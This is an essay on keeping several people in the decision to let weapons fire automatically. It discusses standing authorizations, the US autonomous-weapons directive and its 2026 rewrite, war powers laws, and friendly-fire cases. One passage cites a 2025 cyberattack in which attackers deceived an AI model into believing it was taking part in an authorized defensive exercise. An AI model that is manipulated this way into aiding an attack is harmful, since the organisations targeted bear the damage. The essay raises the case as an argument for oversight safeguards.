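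The campaigners' ban on weapons that target people could still make a coup harder. They want it to cover policing as well as war, so a leader could not release a swarm that finds and shoots protesters on its own. If a person had to select each target, attacking a large crowd would take many operators, and some of them might refuse. This would restore some of the leader's old dependence on soldiers. But the protection would be much weaker if one operator could approve an attack on a whole crowd, or if the leader needed only a few hundred operators and could choose loyal ones.

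## The case for approving limits in advance and exempting defence

A missile battery can fire within seconds and still be carrying out a decision that several people made days earlier. This allows a middle position between having several people approve every shot and dropping that requirement. They take their time deciding where, when and at what a weapon may fire, and the weapon acts at machine speed within those limits. This position usually includes an exemption for defence. The campaigners' treaty and the ICRC's rules would also limit where and for how long a weapon operates, but a single commander could set those limits.

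In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that early approval gives people more control than late approval. By the time a strike reaches someone for approval, an AI system may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, which leaves the approver a narrow choice. Annett and Giordano propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand. Their model uses a weighting function to strengthen or dampen parts of the system's behaviour, preserving slow-changing aims while adjusting fast reactions to the situation.

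The argument about timing is good, but the weighting function suits a single commander better than a group of approvers, who need limits that a non-engineer can understand. Five people can agree on a cap of 40 interceptors and check later whether the battery kept to it. They would struggle to do either with a weighting function, and the engineers who set the weights would hold much of the real authority.

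### How a standing authorization could work

The commander's request for the port battery has to name a type of target, as well as the week of automatic fire, the 30-kilometre zone and the cap of 40 interceptors. The type could be objects below 3,000 metres that are flying toward the port faster than 200 metres a second. Airliners at that height normally fly at less than 130 metres a second, so the battery would not fire at them. It would not fire automatically at a slow attack drone either, but a drone flying at 50 metres a second takes ten minutes to cross the zone, which gives an operator time to decide. A friendly fighter returning low and fast would still be at risk. Gallego asked Hegseth how a revised directive would prevent such friendly fire, and warned that the United States could lose access to bases and airspace abroad because of such incidents.

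The request goes to five approvers, and three must sign. A legislature or a court might appoint some of them, so that not all of them are the leader's subordinates. Each signs with a separate cryptographic key, and the battery unlocks automatic fire only after checking three valid signatures. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, would put such a check outside the AI system, preferably in hardware that the system doesn't control. Safeguards inside an AI model can fail when someone deceives the model. Oktenli cites a 2025 cyberattack on roughly thirty organisations, in which the attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise.

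Oktenli also points out that steps that look harmless can add up to serious harm, which is a reason to cap totals as well as judge single actions. But a cap can leave the port exposed. If the battery fires two interceptors at each missile, a cap of 40 interceptors is enough for only 20 missiles, and an enemy who learns the cap can use decoys to exhaust it. The approvers could set aside a second batch that one officer could release in an emergency and immediately report to the others.

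Before Sunday the approvers look at a record of every shot and decide whether to sign again. If they do nothing, the authorization expires. They can also withdraw it early, which should probably take fewer people than granting it. Letting any one approver withdraw it would be risky, because an enemy could weaken the port's defence by bribing or hacking just one person. Requiring two of the five might be a reasonable compromise. Withdrawal also depends on the message getting through. A drone that loses contact just after receiving a week's authorization could keep attacking for up to a week after the approvers change their minds. With six-hour authorizations, it would have to stop within six hours.

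Oktenli proposes that when approval lapses, the weapon should "fail toward inaction". Before a high-stakes action, the system waits a fixed time for authorization and aborts if none arrives. That works for a drone sent to attack a bridge, but if the port battery does nothing, the missile gets through, and an enemy who knew when the authorization expired could attack a minute later. It would be safer for the battery to go back to requiring its operator to confirm each shot, which would leave the port weaker against a large salvo but not defenceless.

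### What the US directive requires

The United States already requires several people to approve new autonomous weapons in advance, though not particular uses of them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of Directive 3000.09, requires approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three officials must approve the weapon again before the military puts it into service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, and will stop or ask an operator if it cannot. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions or targets requires a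 new review.

This is multi-party authorization but not a distributed veto, because all of these officials answer to the defense secretary and the president. When military need is urgent, the deputy secretary alone can waive the review.

The directive also exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review. The exemption covers a weapon that defends a staffed base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against time-critical or saturation attacks. An operator must be able to step in and stop the weapon, and it may select only equipment as targets, not people. The port battery would probably qualify. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, whether or not the attack is time-critical.

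Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and ordinary purchase approval, and officials must document why the exemption applies. Permission to open fire comes from the rules of engagement (orders that set when, where and against whom a force may fire), not from the exemption.

It is hard to tell how much the review restrains anyone, because outsiders don't know whether the three officials have ever refused anything. In 2019, seven years after the first version, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed senior review, according to Breaking Defense. When reporters asked again in 2023, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

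Officials also describe the directive as stricter than it is. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that choose their own targets.

A weapon also needs no senior review if an operator selects its targets, even when software has found and ranked them and the operator only accepts the list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such targeting software as a separate weapon system. Otherwise, approvers could set careful limits on a drone without limiting the software that chooses where to send it.

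### The rewrite and the Senate bill

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for tightening the definitions and keeping the rest. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some changes to the rules could be secret.

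The memorandum fits poorly with a distributed veto. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and, as Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, places accountability there rather than with outside regulators. A judge or legislator whose signature was needed to unlock a weapon would be outside that chain. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, which rules out a lock that the supplier controls.

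Congress may preserve part of the 2023 policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also set testing standards, create a database of failures and near misses, and bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, and the administration has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee the testing.

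O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provision would effectively override Trump's order, but that may overstate its effect. A statute would stop the Pentagon from dropping the review, but officials could still change any rules the statute didn't cover, and none of the approvers would have to come from outside the Pentagon.

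The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Senator Mark Kelly, who sponsored the provision, voted against the bill as a whole, partly because Trump had defied Congress by going to war with Iran. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The two chambers have to agree on one text, and the bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

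### Acting first and asking afterwards

Approvers won't foresee every attack, so a standing authorization needs a provision for emergencies outside its limits. Germany and the United States both have laws that let the government use force first and go to the legislature afterwards.

Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 requires the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to approve armed deployments abroad. The government's request must state the mission, the area, the maximum number of soldiers and the planned duration, so an approved request is much like a standing authorization that covers soldiers instead of machines. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and it can later revoke its consent. If imminent danger allows no delay, the government may deploy first, but it must then seek approval immediately and end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses.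 In April 2023, for example, the Bundestag approved an evacuation from Sudan three days after German forces had begun it.

A very short operation can avoid the vote. In February 2011 German military aircraft flew 132 people out of Libya, and the government never asked the Bundestag for approval. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that the flights counted as an armed deployment, but that the government doesn't need approval for an emergency operation that is already over and only has to inform the Bundestag promptly. The court reserved the right to review whether the emergency was real. This rule is sensible for an evacuation, but an automated attack might also be over before parliament could meet.

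The German exception has mostly covered rescues, which few legislators want to oppose. The law also applies only to deployments abroad, so it offers little evidence of how such an exception would work during an attack on Germany.

The US Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, near the end of the Vietnam War. It requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation. On paper, Congress can therefore end a war by not authorizing it, though the president can take up to 30 more days if a safe withdrawal requires it.

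Presidents have mostly complied with the reporting rule and avoided the deadline. They have sent Congress more than 130 reports, but only one, President Ford's in 1975 on the rescue of the ship *Mayaguez*, cited the clause that starts the 60-day clock, and that operation was already over. In 1999 the bombing of Yugoslavia lasted 78 days without specific authorization. The Clinton administration argued that Congress had authorized it by funding it. Courts have generally dismissed lawsuits by members of Congress who tried to enforce the resolution. Because of a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on legislative vetoes, Congress probably has to pass a law to order a withdrawal, and the president can veto that law.

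The 2011 dispute over Libya matters most for automated forces. When the 60 days ran out, the Obama administration said that US forces were not engaged in "hostilities", partly because they faced little danger and none were on the ground. In 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs. Drones carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to threaten Americans. If "hostilities" requires danger to one's own soldiers, a war fought by machines may never start the 60-day clock. A law for automated forces would have to define its trigger by what the weapons do to other people.

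Sixty days is also far too long for a rule meant to restrain coups, since a leader with enough armed drones might take a capital in a day. Approval after the fact helps only if a refusal can still change the outcome, which is true of a naval blockade but much less true once a leader has arrested the members of parliament.

### When defence turns into attack

A defensive exemption is useful to a leader who wants to attack, because many attacks look defensive to the side making them. For example, destroying a launcher before it fires protects a port better than intercepting what it fires. An exemption that covers such a strike also covers a surprise attack on every launcher in the enemy's country.

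Wording can deal with much of this. The directive's main exemption applies to local defence that intercepts attempted attacks. A stricter rule could exempt interception only when sensors show that the object is in flight, inside the zone and heading for the port. Striking anything still on the ground would need the approvers' consent, however threatening it looked. Some launchers would therefore escape and fire again. Approvers could reduce this risk with a separate standing authorization for return fire at launchers that radar has tracked firing in the last few minutes. But return fire can start the kind of exchange that the two navies' drones fell into in the strait, so it should have a much lower cap than interception.

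Unlike a zone around a port, a zone around a ship moves, so a government could send an uncrewed vessel into a rival's waters, wait for someone to challenge it, and then let exempt weapons "defend" it. The directive's exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vessels seems open to this abuse. The remedy is to require approval for sending the vessel there, a decision slow enough to allow it. NATO's standing air-defence orders have less of this problem because they mainly protect the allies' own airspace.

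### Interceptors with other uses

Even a narrow exemption for interceptors assumes that they will be used only to intercept. Russia has fired S-300 air-defence missiles at ground targets in Ukrainian cities, and the US Navy's SM-6, an anti-aircraft and anti-missile weapon, can also hit ships. Small interceptor drones are probably a bigger worry at home, because one built to ram other drones can also hit a person.

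The directive forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon outside the exemption without going back for senior approval. But a commander helping a president seize power would ignore this rule. A physical restriction would be harder to get around. The device that checks signatures could also block attacks on ground targets, and changing that setting could require more signatures than ordinary use. Better still, the military could buy some interceptors whose sensors and warheads work poorly against ground targets.

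Engineers with enough time and access could remove most such locks. But a plot that requires altering hundreds of weapons involves more people and takes longer than one that requires a single order, so someone is more likely to refuse or reveal it. Inspectors from outside the chain of command could look for altered weapons, provided the leader can't dismiss the inspectors. The locks also have a military drawback, because a country that is losing a ground war may badly want to fire its air-defence missiles at tanks. Rules on the domestic use of force could forbid attacks on people at home while still allowing missiles to be used this way.

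### Limits too broad to matter

Approvers can also give up their control by authorizing force too broadly. An authorization to attack "hostile forces in the region until further notice" restrains almost nobody, even if every required person has signed it. Congress came close to this in 2001, when it authorized force, with no end date, against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and their protectors. Successive presidents have since used that law against groups that did not exist in 2001.

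One remedy is to describe targets narrowly. The directive's definition of a "specific target group" offers a model, since it covers a particular flotilla of enemy ships but not a type of ship. Approvers have to authorize the interception of a whole class of objects because they can't know which missile will come, but they could usually insist on a particular group for attacks.

Expiry dates are only of limited help. The Bundestag set time limits on Germany's deployment in Afghanistan and kept renewing it for almost twenty years. Renewal did make the government defend the mission in public and ask again for a maximum number of troops. Approvers who meet in secret and renew every week might not achieve even that. If a country has 200 batteries and each weekly renewal needs ten minutes, an approver who reviews them all will spend 33 hours a week on renewals and soon start signing in bulk. It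 would be better to renew ordinary air defence in batches every few months and save close attention for weapons that can attack people or targets on the ground.

The number of signatures required could also rise with each renewal, say from three of five to four of five after two months. This makes it harder to renew an authorization out of habit, but it also makes it easier for a stubborn minority to block renewal during a long war. Approvers also have an incentive to keep signing. If they refuse and a missile hits the port the next day, they will be blamed, but they probably won't be blamed for renewing a power that a leader misuses two years later. Refusing is easier if the battery then goes back to needing its operator's approval for each shot, because the port is still defended.

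## Which military decisions leave no time for people

Approving force in advance, before anyone knows what will turn up, is worth the risk only where people can't decide at the time. The table shows roughly how much time is available for each of ten decisions. For incoming weapons, it gives the flight time, but people have less time than that to decide because detecting the weapon and sending an interceptor take up part of it.

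| Decision | Time available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept a sea-skimming missile | 30 to 95 seconds | Worked out below |
| Intercept rockets or shells | 15 to 90 seconds | Warning times in Sderot and Tel Aviv for rockets from Gaza |
| Stop a small attack drone | About 35 seconds | A drone at 100 km/h, noticed 1 km away |
| Intercept a long-range drone | About 16 minutes | A drone at 185 km/h, detected 50 km away |
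| Respond to a ballistic missile | 4 to 30 minutes | A flight of 300 km, and one between continents |
| Contain a cyberattack | Seconds to hours | The Slammer worm of 2003 reached most vulnerable computers in ten minutes |
| Strike a moving target | Minutes to half an hour | A mobile launcher that leaves after firing |
| Strike a fixed target | Hours to days | The usual US air-planning cycle takes about three days |
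| Start a ground offensive | Weeks to months | Russia massed troops near Ukraine for months before February 2022 |
| Go to war | Days to months | Congress voted on the Gulf War five months after Iraq invaded Kuwait |

Nearly all the decisions people must make in seconds are about stopping something already on its way. Starting an attack usually takes much longer because forces need time to prepare and move.

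Cyberattacks fit this pattern better than they seem to. Software may have to disconnect an infected computer within seconds, but disconnecting it harms nobody else's machines. Retaliating requires knowing who attacked, which often takes days or longer to establish.

Nuclear retaliation is the main exception. A president who wanted to retaliate before intercontinental missiles landed might have ten minutes after confirming the attack. Submarines reduce the pressure to act quickly because they are likely to survive a first strike.

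### A missile over the horizon

Ships face one of the hardest cases, because the Earth's curve hides a missile flying just above the waves until it is close. A radar h₁ metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at h₂ metres from about 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres away. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that is about 28 km. The missile covers this distance in about 95 seconds at 290 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 32 seconds at 850 metres a second.

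The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they want to hit the missile at least 8 km away, their interceptor averages 900 metres a second, and the radar needs ten seconds to confirm the detection. They have about 49 seconds to decide whether to fire at the slower missile and 4 seconds for the faster one. These requirements are invented but plausible. They fit *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a US Navy training text that puts the time between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it at under a minute.

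A higher radar gives people more time. From an aircraft at 9,000 metres, the horizon for the same missile is about 400 km away, and the slower missile needs 23 minutes to cover that distance. Real radars may not pick out a small missile at that range, but detecting it at half the distance would still leave time for a telephone call. A navy that wants people to approve interceptions can therefore gain some of the time it needs by putting radar on aircraft.

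An enemy can also take that time away by striking radar aircraft. The US Air Force had only 16 E-3 radar aircraft before its war with Iran began in February 2026, according to Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026). In March, an Iranian strike hit one on the ground in Saudi Arabia. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists it as damaged, though photographs suggested it was beyond repair.

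### What several approvals cost in time

Suppose n approvers respond independently, and each one's response time follows an exponential distribution with an average of m seconds. Most answers then come fairly quickly and a few come very late. The average wait for the k-th approval is

m(1/n + 1/(n−1) + ... + 1/(n−k+1)).

The first term is the average wait for the fastest of the n people, the second is the additional wait for the fastest of those remaining, and so on. If there are five approvers and m is 60 seconds, the successive waits are 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60 seconds. Three of five approvals therefore take 47 seconds on average, and five of five take 137. A lone approver takes 60 seconds on average, so a three-of-five rule is faster than relying on one person.

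The third of five approvals would take 47 seconds on average, just under the 49 seconds available for the slower missile. On the same assumptions, it would arrive in time about 61% of the time, compared with 56% for a lone approver and only 5% for all five. Against the faster missile, a lone approver would answer within the 4 seconds available about 6% of the time, and three of five almost never would. No sensible navy would accept any of these odds, so the ship needs permission to fire before the missile appears.

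A long-range drone detected 50 km away leaves 16 minutes, which is ample for three approvals. But if a hundred drones arrive together and the approvers take 47 seconds to consider each one in turn, they need 78 minutes and will have judged only about 20 when the drones arrive. They could instead give a single approval to shoot down every drone in a defined zone, which still takes 47 seconds. This would be a standing authorization given during the attack, so they could base it on what the radar was showing at that moment instead of on a forecast made days before.

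All these numbers are illustrative, and they generously assume that approvers' delays are independent and that reading a message takes no time. Real delays are rarely independent, since all five approvers may be asleep at four in the morning or waiting for the same briefing. If all five always took equally long, three approvals would take as long as one, and spare approvers would save no time. Adding 20 seconds of reading time raises the three-of-five average from 47 seconds to 67, which is too long for the slower missile.

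Jamming makes some approvers unreachable. Under a three-of-five rule, if the enemy cuts off one approver, getting three approvals from the remaining four takes 65 seconds on average. If two are cut off, all three who remain must approve, which takes 110 seconds on average. If three are cut off, the remaining two cannot approve the use of force. A five-of-five rule fails as soon as the enemy cuts off one person. A state could reduce this risk by giving each approver several ways to answer, including a landline.

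### How existing defences divide the work

The Phalanx gun has the least time because it is a ship's last defence. Its effective range is roughly 1.5 km, which the slower missile crosses in about five seconds. In practice, the crew's decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic.

Leaving a ship's automatic defenses off can be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun designed to shoot down missiles, was on standby and never fired. The US military then revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains need not wait to be shot at before firing. In July 1988 an American captain working under the new rules shot down an airliner.

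Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, lets a crew choose how much to automate. In its most automatic mode, it can fire at tracks that meet criteria the crew has set, which navies call "doctrine". In other modes, a person has to authorize the shot. The Ship Self-Defense System, for ships without Aegis, has a similar range of modes, from advising the crew to firing automatically. Doctrine works much like a standing authorization, except that the ship's own officers usually set it and the captain can change it at sea.

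Israel's Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land and does not intercept those heading for open ground. In most public accounts, an operator still authorizes the launch of an interceptor. With 15 seconds of warning, though, the operator is mostly checking that nothing is obviously wrong, and there is no time for several people to approve the launch.

On land, the US Marine Corps has begun training with MADIS, a vehicle-mounted system that can jam drones or attack them with missiles and a 30 mm cannon. Defense One reported a $200 million contract to make it more autonomous. Unlike Phalanx, MADIS may have to engage drones over a town.

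Ukraine leaves some interceptions to machines but keeps people involved in attacks on the ground. Its Octopus interceptor drone can detect and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception, according to *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion article about the Ukrainian front. *Human vs. Machine* argues that requiring approval for every interception during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the machines act. This is plausible, but the article gives no casualty figures. It also reports that full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine, where most systems automate navigation or the last part of the flight and people choose the targets.

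For attacks, Ukraine uses an AI platform called Avengers, which can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from video, but people still validate the targets. The Cipher Brief article warns that exhausted analysts may approve whatever the software proposes, and suggests treating an approval rate near 100% as a warning sign.

The worry is reasonable, but the problem is more about staffing than speed. Giving each of the 12,000 targets one minute takes 200 hours, or one 40-hour week for five people. Giving each target three separate one-minute reviews in that week takes 15 people, and five-minute reviews take 75. That is a lot of trained analysts for a country short of soldiers, but an army could find them. More analysts would not help if a decision had to be made within five seconds.

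### The *Vincennes*

Cases where air defences hit the wrong aircraft show how people and machines fail under time pressure. They are a biased sample, because correct interceptions rarely prompt an inquiry. Their causes differ, and more approvers would have helped in only some cases.

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the events from the ship's data tapes. The crew detected the aircraft just after take-off, seven minutes before the captain decided to fire. The captain learned of the possible threat about four minutes before firing and had less than a minute to make the final decision. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and one of its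 two guns had jammed.

The crew had little time, but the radar data correctly showed an airliner climbing normally in its assigned corridor. Early on, a sailor had picked up a signal that matched an Iranian F-14 fighter and may have come from another aircraft on the ground, and most of the crew accepted that identification. Another crew member then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The inquiry thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

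A second person also approved the attack. About three minutes before firing, the captain told the regional task force that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and asked permission to engage it. The commander relied on the captain's mistaken identification and agreed, apparently within a minute, on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. The aircraft did not answer the warnings.

Senior officers disagreed about how much that mistake mattered. The head of Central Command thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, and noted that the captain's air-defence adviser could have checked it by glancing at the console in front of him. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was flying towards the ship and not answering. If the chairman was right, the captain would have needed to know the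 aircraft's identity as well as its height to decide differently.

Two more approvers at headquarters, hearing only the *Vincennes*' reports, would probably also have agreed to the use of force. An approver on the frigate USS *Sides* would have been more useful, because they would have had separate information and might have refused. The *Sides* was about 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft, and its data also fitted a commercial flight.

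### The Patriot shootdowns

Machine error was more to blame in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had mistaken one aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars and the other for a ballistic missile. The batteries had no general mission to shoot down aircraft. Approvers might set the same kind of limit, permitting fire at missiles but not aircraft, but here it did not protect aircraft that the system had classified as missiles.

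The Patriot batteries ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software. That made sense for heavy missile attacks, but the batteries faced only nine threatening missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. When friendly flights outnumber missiles by that much, a large share of even a very accurate system's alarms can be false. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. In practice, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements.

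Operators had little time to catch these errors. In the Tornado case they had less than ten seconds, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which draws on a study of the Patriot by John Hawley. The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Before the second shootdown, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realizing that the system would then fire automatically. A three-person rule could fail in the same way if the approvers thought they were authorizing only preparation.

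The Defense Science Board also blamed the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, which had often performed badly in exercises, and poor links that could leave a battery "very much alone". It recommended giving operators more control. But it judged the missile defence a substantial success, since the batteries engaged all nine missiles and none did any damage. Requiring approval for each shot might have saved the two aircraft but also let a missile through.

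### Flight PS752

Missing approval mattered most in the shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752. On January 8, 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down the airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the unit had moved its launcher without realigning the radar, which was then 107 degrees off. The airliner was leaving Tehran but seemed to be coming from a different direction. The operator reported the target, but his message never reached the command centre. Less than a minute after making the report, he fired without the permission his orders required.

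This account comes from Iran, whose forces shot down the aircraft, and Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, criticised it as incomplete. If it is accurate, a launcher that physically could not fire without a code from the command centre would have saved the aircraft. But because the link to the command centre had failed, that launcher also could not have fired at a real cruise missile. Iran was expecting American retaliation that night, so its commanders might well have refused to use such a launcher.

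### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

On March 2, 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed only "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean a ground battery. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated a Patriot system as the likely cause and linked it to the dangers of AI. Air Force Times later reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired on the jets, so the shooter was a pilot.

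The reason for the pilot's mistake is still unclear. Iranian airmen told state television that their low-technology F-5 jets had caused the confusion by flying into Kuwait (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*), though they had an obvious motive to claim credit. If their account is true, the Kuwaiti pilot had enemy and friendly jets nearby and probably very little time to tell them apart.

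On December 4 an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iran had launched several drones and missiles in the area. The pilot survived. The military's preliminary explanation is "incorrect targeting" (Pitas and Lang 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It has not said who or what chose the target, so the case is not yet evidence for or against automation.

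The explanation is clearer for an earlier American case, in December 2024, when the US Navy shot down one of its own fighters over the Red Sea. Abraham (2026), in *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft*, says that the Navy's investigators blamed too little joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion among units. Involving more people does little good if they haven't practised working together.

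### Slower decisions behind the mistakes

In several of these cases, an earlier, slower decision had left the crew in a bad position. About half an hour passed between Iranian boats firing at the *Vincennes*' helicopter and the ship opening fire on them, and during that time the ship steamed towards the boats. It ended up inside Iranian waters, as Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1988, acknowledged in 1992. It was also close to the route of a scheduled flight. Iran had several hours to close the airspace around Tehran before PS752 took off. The US military had known for years that its identification equipment was unreliable.

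More approvers would not necessarily have chosen better. The task force had also given the *Vincennes* permission to fire on the boats, and closing an airport can look like an overreaction if no attack comes. But these decisions left time to consult someone with different information, such as an air-traffic controller, while the final decisions to fire left barely any. Before allowing a battery near an airport to fire automatically, approvers could require that flights stop or keep to agreed corridors, and that the crew test the battery's radar alignment and its link to headquarters.

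## Whether faster decisions and full automation win wars

The belief that speed wins wars combines three claims. The first is that faster reactions win engagements, which are single clashes such as a missile attack on a ship. The second is that faster planning wins campaigns, which are series of operations over weeks or months. The third and boldest is that taking people out of decisions wins wars. Only the first has strong support. A gun that reacts within five seconds can stop a missile that a slower gun would miss, and AI pilots routinely beat human ones in the close-range contests that impressed Kendall. But most decisions that several people could approve are about campaigns and wars.

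### Boyd's loop

John Boyd developed his theory of the OODA loop from air combat. He had flown F-86 fighters in the Korean War, and he later argued that they beat the Soviet-built MiG-15 partly because their pilots could see more and change manoeuvre faster. The loop consists of observing, orienting (working out what is going on), deciding and acting. If one pilot completes it in four seconds and the other needs six, the slower pilot is soon responding to a situation that has already changed.

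The US Marine Corps built this idea into its 1989 manual *Warfighting*, which describes decision-making as a competition for time in which the consistently faster side gains a large, often decisive advantage. When the loop is drawn as a circle with four equal steps, shortening every step looks like an easy way to win. The hyperwar writers take this reasoning to its conclusion by having machines make the decisions.

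Boyd's own version of the OODA loop put less emphasis on speed. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) contrasts the "simple" loop with the "real" one that Boyd presented in 1995, which has orientation at its centre. Orientation draws on culture, experience and new information, and it shapes what people notice, which options they consider and how they act, so a mistake in orientation spreads to every other step. The crew of the *Vincennes* went through the loop in minutes, but they had mistaken an airliner for a fighter, and going faster would not have corrected that.

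According to Johnson, some critics think Boyd's loop is useful for dogfights but not much use for nuclear brinkmanship, civil wars or insurgencies. Boyd's defenders reply that he meant it as an aid to thinking, not as a tested theory of victory. If so, it can't serve as evidence that the faster side wins wars. The fuller version of the loop is also hard to test, because whenever a slower side wins, someone can say afterwards that it was better oriented.

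Johnson also argues that AI can't reliably help commanders understand a strategic situation, let alone replace them. That claim is now too sweeping, because AI has improved so much since 2022, but Johnson's reading of Boyd doesn't depend on it. Extra approvers slow the deciding step, but they can also correct a bad orientation if they have information or experience the commander lacks.

### Ukraine's drones still have pilots

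Drones now fly roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS. They caused 70–80% of casualties in 2025, by estimates reported in *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu's 2026 study for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Ukraine alone uses about 9,000 drones a day, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment by Steckler, a former Army aviation officer.

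Nobody has published a count of the drones that find and attack targets on their own, but they are clearly a small minority. Steckler found that unmanned systems in Ukraine still need at least one pilot and often a crew. The usual weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, and CSIS puts the crew for one FPV strike at three to six people. CSIS contradicts itself on full autonomy, stating first that nobody has fielded a drone that can do the whole job itself, with Russia's V2U coming closest, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Interceptors such as Ukraine's Octopus are closer to full autonomy because an object in the sky is easier to pick out than a soldier in a wood.

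True swarms are rarer still. Ukrainian developers are working on them, but the technology is immature and a pilot still controls the drones. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes AI guidance for drones, called the state of swarming "overstated".

One problem is that software fails to recognize many targets. Air Force Times quoted a Ukrainian estimate that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets, because the rest are camouflaged. It also cited 2024 Pentagon data showing that Maven, the US military's main targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then.

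Because of jamming, some drones now carry software that completes the attack if the link fails after the pilot has chosen a target. A CSIS report of March 2025, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%, though they still don't hit very precisely. Automation achieves this by getting drones through the jamming, not by making decisions faster.

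Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that connects them to the pilot, and jammers can't block its signal. The cable limits where the drone can go, but it lets a person watch and steer until impact. An army could therefore keep human approval for at least some short-range attacks, even under heavy jamming.

### Why the front has moved so little

Russia captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, although both armies could find and hit targets much faster than in 2022. Kasapoğlu explains that attacks stall because drones spot the attackers as they gather, precision weapons hit them before they reach the fighting, and their supply vehicles are easier to destroy than troops in trenches. A no-man's-land now extends about six miles on each side of the front line. Under these conditions, quick strikes mostly help the defender.

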